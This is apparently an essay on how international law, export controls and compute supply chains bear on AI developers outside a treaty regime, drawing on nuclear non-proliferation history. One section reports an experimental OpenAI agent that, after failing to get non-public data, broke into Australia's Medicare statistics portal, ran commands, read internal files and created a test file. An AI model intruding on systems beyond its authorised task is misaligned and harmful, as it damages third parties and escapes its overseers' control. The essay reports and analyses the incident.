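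The Council usually deals with particular crises, but it has occasionally laid down general rules. In April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology, it unanimously passed Resolution 1540. The resolution requires all states to refrain from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such efforts, and to control the relevant materials. These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, although none has joined the NPT. India complained during the debate that the Council was prescribing laws to national parliaments. A committee follows up on states' reports, but it has no inspectors.

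An AI version could require every state to stop private developers from training above a set limit without a licence. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. A permanent member may veto Chapter VII measures even when they target it, so the Council cannot force a cap on either leading AI power. On 23 September, as Coker notes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Council for strong global standards, but the United States can veto any resolution that contains them.

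The veto does not protect smaller states. The United States and China might well agree on a resolution that let each of them license its own companies and obliged every other state to prevent unlicensed training. Such a resolution would revive India's complaint that the NPT creates two classes of state, and it would be poorly enforced in unwilling countries. Even so, it is the quickest way that a chip-importing state, or a company without a powerful host state, could lose its legal freedom to train.

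### Harm to other countries

States also have duties that don't depend on a new treaty or resolution. From the 1920s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause such injury in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay damages and imposed controls on how the smelter operated.

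The Corfu Channel case added a requirement of knowledge. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The ICJ still held Albania responsible in 1949, because a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The court inferred that Albania knew about the mines from the close watch it kept on the channel, though control of the waters alone would not have proved this. The court allowed the inference because a victim often cannot gather evidence inside another state's territory.

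Later cases describe this as a duty of due diligence. A state must take the measures reasonably available to it, but is not automatically responsible when harm occurs. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm also applies to states outside the climate treaties. A non-party that does not cooperate with the treaty system carries the full burden of showing that its policies meet that duty. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, a state could still refuse to join an AI treaty but would have to show by other means that it was controlling its developers properly.

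Whether they would do so is uncertain. Governments accepted in a 2015 UN report that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber operations, but they listed this as a voluntary norm. Israel and New Zealand have since doubted that a binding duty exists for cyberspace, while many European governments say it does.

### The Australian portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, possibly the first known case of its kind, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research public spending per person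 on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It then read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public.

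The United States could be responsible in two ways. The first is attribution. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a private company's act counts as the state's own if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Regulating a company or buying from it is not enough. The question is straightforward here, although *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* calls attribution one of AI's central challenges. OpenAI was training its own product, and no public evidence suggests that an American agency directed it.

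Australia's other option would be to argue that the United States failed in its duty to prevent harm. It would have to show all of the following:

- **Territory.** The agent was operating from the United States, or at least from systems under American jurisdiction. An American developer may use data centres abroad, so OpenAI's nationality does not settle this.
- **A violated right.** The intrusion infringed Australia's rights as a state. France treats many intrusions into its systems by other states as violations of sovereignty, while the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. If a state could lawfully have done the same thing, it is hard to blame the United States for failing to stop a company from doing it.
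- **Knowledge.** American officials knew of the danger, or the circumstances justify inferring that they did.
- **A failure to act.** They had reasonable means of preventing the breach and did not use them.
- **Serious harm.** The damage was grave enough to meet the standard in the Trail Smelter case.

Australia would probably fail to prove knowledge or harm. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, and nothing published shows that Washington knew earlier. The breach also came before the July attack on Hugging Face, which made the danger widely known. As for harm, investigators have found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

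The facts may be less settled than these statements suggest. OpenAI said in its September email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys, but IT-Online's summary of the company's later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Australia depends on OpenAI's logs for much of what it knows, much as Britain depended on evidence that Albania controlled.

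A similar breach in 2027 would give Australia a much stronger claim. The United States could no longer say it had no reason to expect American AI agents to break into foreign systems, and it would have to explain what it had done about the problem. Gaps in its own law could then count against it. The main American computer-crime statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an autonomous program causes the intrusion, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

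Even a good claim might never reach a judge, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance during the Nicaragua case, and China has none in force. Australia has more options under its own law, because the Lotus judgment allowed Turkey to prosecute a foreigner for an act whose effects fell on a Turkish ship. The same judgment that supports an outsider's freedom to train models therefore also supports other states' right to prosecute when a model causes damage on their territory. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has asked for advice on whether to refer the breach to the federal police, and his government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an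 Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

### How quickly a home state can act against a firm

A company has no sovereignty to invoke, so it depends heavily on its home state. That state may support the company against other governments but generally has no international duty to do so. The state can also shut down much of the company's business at very short notice.

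Anthropic received a US export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive suspended access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day.

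The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It complied with the order but argued that other public models could already find the same minor software flaws. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, and describes it as the first known use of American export control powers of this kind.

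The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations (reportedly about 100) that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order.

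The episode is strong evidence that a home state can cut off a frontier company's customers within hours, without a new law or a court hearing. It is weaker evidence about training. The order dealt with access, and Anthropic did not mention any instruction to stop developing models in its statement, although cutting off foreign staff could have slowed research. The United States was also acting for its own security. A treaty would need it to use the same powers when another country was at risk, and it did not do so for Australia. The directive reached Anthropic less than a week before the portal breach, so Washington would find it hard to argue that it had no way to control its developers.

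### A firm that moves to a permissive state

A company facing strict rules at home might move to a country that has stayed outside the regime and regulates developers lightly. The host would break no treaty by admitting the company, which might comply fully with the host's law. Other states could not send police after it, because the Lotus judgment also confirms that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Using force would raise far more serious legal problems.

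The state a company is leaving has its best chance to act before the move. It can require a licence to export chips or a model's weights (its trained parameters). The United States adopted such a rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. However, weights are files, so a determined company could copy them abroad before officials noticed.

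A country can still regulate its citizens after the company they work for moves abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, and within days companies began taking American staff off the work. An AI company that left the United States could lose many of its researchers in the same way. China has also tried to keep some authority over departing firms. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with its export and investment rules. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it could move much more easily than a frontier developer could.

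Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules. Other governments cannot dictate where a ship is registered, but they can inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and detain those that fall below international standards. An AI company that relocated would face similar controls under the EU AI Act, but only if it offered its models in Europe.

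The duty to prevent harm still applies to the host. Other governments could send it formal notice of what the company was doing and what damage they feared, which would make it very hard for the host to claim ignorance. The notice would oblige the host to take reasonable precautions and to act if the company's agents began attacking foreign systems, but it would not make training itself illegal. A host with few technical staff might not manage even these steps, and the standard of diligence takes some account of a state's means.

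The move is therefore legally possible, but it makes the company dependent on another government, probably one with less leverage over chip suppliers than the one it left.

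## What an outsider needs in order to keep developing

The freedom to train a model is worth little without the means to do it. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 H100s

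*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prices 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, the chips for this run would cost about $4.5 billion.

In practice, a developer needs more chips than the final training run uses, because it also runs experiments beforehand and serves customers afterwards. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. Most of its research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. An outsider with exactly 145,000 chips could complete the run but would have none to spare for the experiments needed to learn how to do it well.

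The table lists the main inputs. The times in the last column are rough and assume that present suppliers stop selling.

| Input | Where most of it is | Who could withhold it | How long a substitute would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | American designers, Taiwanese factories | The US and Taiwan; cloud companies, for rented chips | Into the 2030s for China, longer for others |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | South Korea and the US | Several years for China |
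| Advanced lithography machines | The Netherlands | The Netherlands and the US | After 2030 for China |
| Electricity and buildings | Widely spread | The host government | Four months to several years |
| Researchers | The US and China | Their home governments, in part | Months to hire, years to train |
| Algorithms | Leading developers, though ideas spread | Leading developers, in part | Usually months |
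| Capital | The US | Investors and lenders | None needed if a state pays |
| Customers | Large, rich markets | The governments of those markets | None needed if a state pays |

### Chips and the machines that make them

*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note by the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the United States' share of the world's frontier AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent, the EU's at less than 5 per cent and everyone else's at about 5 per cent. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

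Several leading developers own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of rented compute, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. A cloud company could cut off a tenant on the day it decided to. A ban on chip sales acts slowly against an outsider with a large stock, because the chips it already owns keep working. They do become less competitive as newer hardware comes out. Nvidia claims that its 2026 generation, Rubin, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one.

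Nvidia has over 80 per cent of the AI chip market, by MUFG's figures, but it depends on a chain of suppliers that an outsider would have to reproduce. The chain includes TSMC's factories, ASML's lithography machines and the makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that supply each processor with data. South Korean companies dominate HBM supply. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warns that Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, could miss its target for lack of memory even if its manufacturer solves every other problem.

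### What China can make for itself

China is the only country under export controls with a serious chance of building the whole chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's output reaches only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

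Some of Huawei's output still relies on foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the stockpile this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips contain Chinese HBM. At roughly half an H100 each, they equal about 120,000 H100s, slightly fewer than the example run needs. Another 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in quantity, but Huawei designed those chips for one stage of running finished models, where slow memory matters less.

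Moving production to China may also have reduced the performance of each Huawei chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60 per cent as well as an H100. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC. The 2026 model, the Ascend 950, relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and has about half the performance of an H100, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Epoch thinks Huawei made the 950's processors smaller because large ones from SMIC would too often contain defects.

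Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It plans systems of up to 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. This could work well if Huawei's software could divide a job efficiently among thousands of chips, but so far the evidence is discouraging. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei hardware with help from Huawei's engineers, but it could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

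With only Chinese memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of the nearly 100 million Epoch expects from Nvidia that year. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Epoch's estimate rises to 12 to 18 million in 2030, still far below Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Chinese replacements for ASML's best machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. China, the country best placed to replace the foreign supply chain, is therefore at least five years from doing so completely.

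Imports fill part of the gap, including chips smuggled into China in breach of export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. China's total would then be about two million H100-equivalents, enough for a dozen runs like the example at once if one developer controlled it all.

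MUFG's shares of compute imply that the United States has five times as much as China, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the advantage at roughly sixteen times. The two figures may measure different things, since other accounts describe the sixteenfold advantage as one in training compute. On either figure, China has enough compute for individual frontier training runs, but its developers have much less room for experiments.

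### Electricity

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. The example run would therefore need about 200 megawatts. Bahrain has an aluminium smelter that uses eight times as much, so a fairly small country could power one such run.

The leading developers need far more. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A company that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run between several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

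Foreign governments have little direct control over a country's electricity. They could refuse to sell equipment, and buyers already wait years for large gas turbines, which come mostly from three companies. Data centres can be built quickly when power is available. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took about four months and a planned gigawatt-scale site that would take twelve.

China has been adding power for data centres especially fast, but electricity helps only an outsider that has chips to run. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear Chinese progress often mistake resources for useful capabilities.

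### Researchers, money and customers

More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. A government can restrict whom its own citizens work for, as the United States did in 2022 for Americans working with Chinese chip plants, but not whom foreigners work for. Access to researchers is therefore a much bigger weakness for a company that leaves its home country, or for a state with few researchers of its own, than for China. If AI systems take over more of the research, chips may partly replace people, which would favour whoever has the most chips.

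Capital is heavily concentrated in the United States. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives $12.4 billion for China but warns that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

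Private developers have to earn or borrow the money for development, so they need customers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give away their best models. A company that lost access to the American and European markets would struggle to pay for its next model, even if it could still buy chips. A government that treats AI as a security matter can pay for development from taxes. For the United States or China, $4.5 billion for chips is a small part of the defence budget, and many middle-sized states could also afford it.

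### Algorithms, and why a fixed target gets easier

Algorithms are the hardest input to withhold. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and anyone can study the models that Chinese companies release. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this roughly in half. The estimate is second-hand here, and distillation is hard to separate from ordinary imitation. If the estimate is even roughly right, an outsider would fall noticeably further behind if the leading companies managed to block its access to their models.

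Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the need falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years, and the number of chips required drops from 145,000 to about 5,400. Those chips would cost about $170 million at the 2025 price and need less than 8 megawatts.

The rate is uncertain. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (range five to fourteen). That is a yearly reduction by a factor of 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly factor was about four. Across the range of 1.8 to 5.3, the number of chips needed after three years is between 1,000 and 24,000.

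Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested past improvements in 2025 and found that much of the gain came from methods that help more as models get larger, and that progress for small models had been much slower. The figure of 5,400 therefore looks optimistic, although the outsider in the example starts from a large run.

The frontier, meanwhile, keeps moving. The leaders use the same better algorithms and also buy more hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the compute in frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run would change as follows:

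| Years from now | To match today's frontier model | To match the frontier model of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| 1 | 48,000 | 725,000 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 3.6 million |
| 3 | 5,400 | 18 million |

If an outsider started level with the leaders but could never get more than its 145,000 chips, it would fall about seven months further behind every year. Better algorithms would make its chips three times as productive each year, while the leaders would improve fifteenfold a year, threefold from algorithms and fivefold from hardware. After three years the outsider would have 27 times the effective compute it began with, but the leaders would have reached that level after about 15 months, leaving the outsider 21 months behind.

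Eighteen million H100s is more than the world had at the start of 2026, so the fivefold growth may well slow, and the outsider would then fall behind more slowly. An international cap could slow the frontier much more. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold that 290 H100s could reach in 100 days. If members kept to that limit, an outsider with a few thousand chips could soon train larger models than any of them. The stricter the cap, the fewer chips an outsider needs to overtake the members, which is why so much of a proposal like this concerns controlling chips everywhere.

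### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months as the current figure.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI gives models the same tests and estimates each one's ability from the questions it gets right. DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. The gap is small on familiar public tests, such as a graduate-level science test on which DeepSeek scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. It is much larger on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, where DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI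 belongs to one side of the competition, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

Rankings based on users' preferences show a much smaller gap. Caixin Global reports a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten leading American models in a ranking for web-page programming. A week later, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below them in cybersecurity. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. People comparing two answers may not notice a difference that becomes obvious in a long, difficult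 task, so the harder tests are a better guide to whether an outsider can stay at the frontier.

The lag may now be growing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap in scores was eight points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months, so the four-month figure may slightly understate the lag. Either way, an outsider that cannot train a large model can start from one that is less than a year behind the frontier.

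Scher and colleagues use similar lags to estimate what a pause would achieve. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The six-month figure fits the measurements well. It is the time needed to reach the point where the Americans stopped. Progress beyond that point might be slower, because Chinese developers would have no stronger model to imitate and much less compute. The two-year figure is harder to check. Countries outside the United States, China and the EU hold about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for several runs like the example, but it is spread among many owners, few of whom have trained a model near the frontier. A company that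 could rent American chips left idle by the pause might need much less than two years.

### Training without a large data centre

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool many people's computers over the internet. Only these communities' decentralised networks could train models without a large site or a rich owner.

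The main technical obstacle is communication, because computers that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. Epoch calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years using the simplest method and ordinary home connections. Newer methods let each participant train alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates, and compress those updates, but the model learns a little less. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the same pattern held for 10,000 participants, they would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

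The largest decentralised training runs so far used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also finds promising results mainly for models with a few billion parameters. Templar, the largest active network Epoch found in late 2025, had about as much useful computing power as 2,250 H100s and would need nearly 18 years to complete the example run.

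Decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold. At those rates, they would be the same size in five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, because the networks would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. The largest volunteer project ever, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it had enough power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, although AI training would have used that power less efficiently. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a network of that size could match the example run's capability in about three years, or four and a half with the full sixfold penalty, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

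A network can do more if it starts from someone else's model. In 2025 Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an open Alibaba model through reinforcement learning. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems, which requires less communication between machines. This approach is cheap and would be hard to stop, but the network depended on Alibaba for the expensive initial training.

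### What each outsider could sustain

The United States could stay at the frontier for years outside an international regime. Its companies own most of the AI chips, and it has the money to buy more. Its main weakness is that TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, although some production has moved to Arizona. Other countries would do themselves serious harm by exploiting this, since most of them also depend on American technology.

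China could continue too, but probably not at the frontier if it lost all foreign chips and memory. It already has enough hardware for large runs, and its own production could support roughly one new run of the example's size each year from 2026, rising to several by 2028. That would let it keep developing capable models indefinitely. It would most likely fall further behind the leaders into the 2030s unless a treaty slowed them or Chinese factories improved faster than Epoch expects.

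A state that imports its chips could keep using the ones it already has. India's government programme, for example, had gathered about 38,000 AI chips of various kinds by late 2025, spread among several private providers. If India could combine them, and if they averaged the power of an H100, it could match the capability of the example run a little over a year later. It could not follow the frontier beyond that without new imports, and building a domestic chip industry would take well over a decade. Such a state could remain a capable follower for several years, until its chips wore out or became obsolete.

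A company without a supportive state is in the weakest position, because its cloud provider can switch it off and its host can cut its power. If it owned its chips and had a friendly host, it would have the same prospects as a small chip-importing state, but it would also need to find customers. A decentralised network can probably continue for as long as its members want. For the rest of this decade, though, it will mostly improve models that larger developers have chosen to release, and it cannot train a near-frontier model from scratch.

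## Nuclear programmes outside the treaty, and how some were brought in

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of governments pursuing a dangerous technology outside a regime that almost every other state has joined. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT. South Africa built weapons outside it, then dismantled them and joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal, and tested its first weapon three years later. Without signing the treaty or giving up its weapons, India regained most of the civil nuclear trade it had lost and came closer to recognition than any other state outside the treaty.

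### Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa

In 1957 France agreed to build Israel a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and helped with an underground plant for extracting plutonium. Israel probably had its first weapons by the war of June 1967. The historian Avner Cohen has reconstructed an unwritten understanding of September 1969, in which Prime Minister Golda Meir assured President Nixon that Israel would neither test nor declare a weapon, and Nixon stopped pressing it to sign the NPT. Staying outside the treaty has had fairly minor consequences for Israel. It has no nuclear power stations, because suppliers will not sell it reactors, and it faces regular complaints at the IAEA. According to a background paper from the United Nations (2025), the agency's members asked in 1988 for a study of how inspection could work across the Middle East while they waited for Israel to open all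 its sites, which it still has not done.

In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate their controls. In 1992 the group banned nuclear sales to any state that did not accept inspection of its whole nuclear programme, except the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT. This effectively cut off India, Pakistan and Israel (Squassoni, 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*). India had its own reactor designs and some uranium, so its programme survived, but by 2008 its power reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel.

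Pakistan began its weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971. A. Q. Khan brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and China reportedly provided a weapon design. The United States cut off aid in 1979, restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, after the Soviets had left. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998. The United States then imposed sanctions on both countries, which hurt Pakistan's weaker economy much more than India's. In September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again, the United States lifted most of the sanctions.

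South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. It mined its own uranium, developed its own enrichment method, and completed six bombs. The United States refused to deliver fuel for South Africa's power station near Cape Town, and South Africa lost its seat on the IAEA's board, although most of the sanctions it faced were a response to apartheid. By late 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and President F. W. de Klerk was preparing to end white rule. The bombs had little military use left and were an obstacle to normal relations. De Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle them, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but he told parliament about the programme only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium that remained and found no sign that any was missing.

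### North Korea's disputed withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had made. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

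That bargain collapsed in late 2002. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*), and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing immediately. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It also gave the same two reasons as it had that year, an American military exercise and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

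The claim depends on whether a state can pause a notice of withdrawal and resume it ten years later, which Article X does not provide for. If the suspension cancelled the old notice, North Korea had to give a new one and wait three months. One could reply that three months passed anyway, so everyone had had notice by 10 April 2003. But VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reports that the next day Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure.

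The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that North Korea's safeguards agreement lasts only while the country is a party to the NPT. The inspectors' right to return therefore depended on whether the withdrawal was valid. Even a valid withdrawal would not have excused breaches that North Korea committed as a member.

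The other parties have avoided deciding whether North Korea has left the NPT. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to say whether the country was absent or no longer a member. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council's wording is less clear. In 2006 it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and return to the NPT, and "return" implies that it had left.

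None of this has restrained North Korea. It has tested six weapons and probably has dozens, and the UN has responded with sanctions that ban most of its former exports. In May 2026 its UN envoy said that it would not be bound by the NPT "under any circumstances whatsoever" (The New Indian Express, *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). In September a vice foreign minister told the General Assembly that its nuclear status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally" (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026).

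North Korea has had some protection from larger powers. In 1993 most of the Security Council seemed ready to demand that it stay in the treaty, but China's opposition reduced the resolution to a request for inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. Observers cited by The New Indian Express believe that Russia has more recently provided economic and technical help in return for troops and shells. China has not formally accepted North Korea's nuclear programme. In November its ambassador in Seoul said that China's position was unchanged and that states must uphold the treaty's authority (Kim 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*).

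### How India won its exemption

India's return began with a political decision by the United States, which wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China. The *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* set out the bargain on 18 July 2005. Bush called India a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", avoiding the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon state", which India could not claim because its first explosion came after the 1967 cut-off. He promised to seek changes in American law and to persuade other suppliers to sell to India.

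Prime Minister Singh promised to separate India's civil and military plants and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. He also agreed to sign an additional protocol, which normally gives inspectors more information and wider access. India would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls, and refrain from passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It would also support a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons.

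The separation plan followed in March 2006. According to *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2006), the main test for listing a plant as civilian was whether inspection would harm India's national security, and India alone would decide. India would exclude even a plant that did no military work if it stood inside a larger military site.

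| Part of India's programme | Offered for inspection | Kept outside |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power reactors, built or under construction | 14, in stages up to 2014 | 8 |
| Fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium as they run | None | Both |
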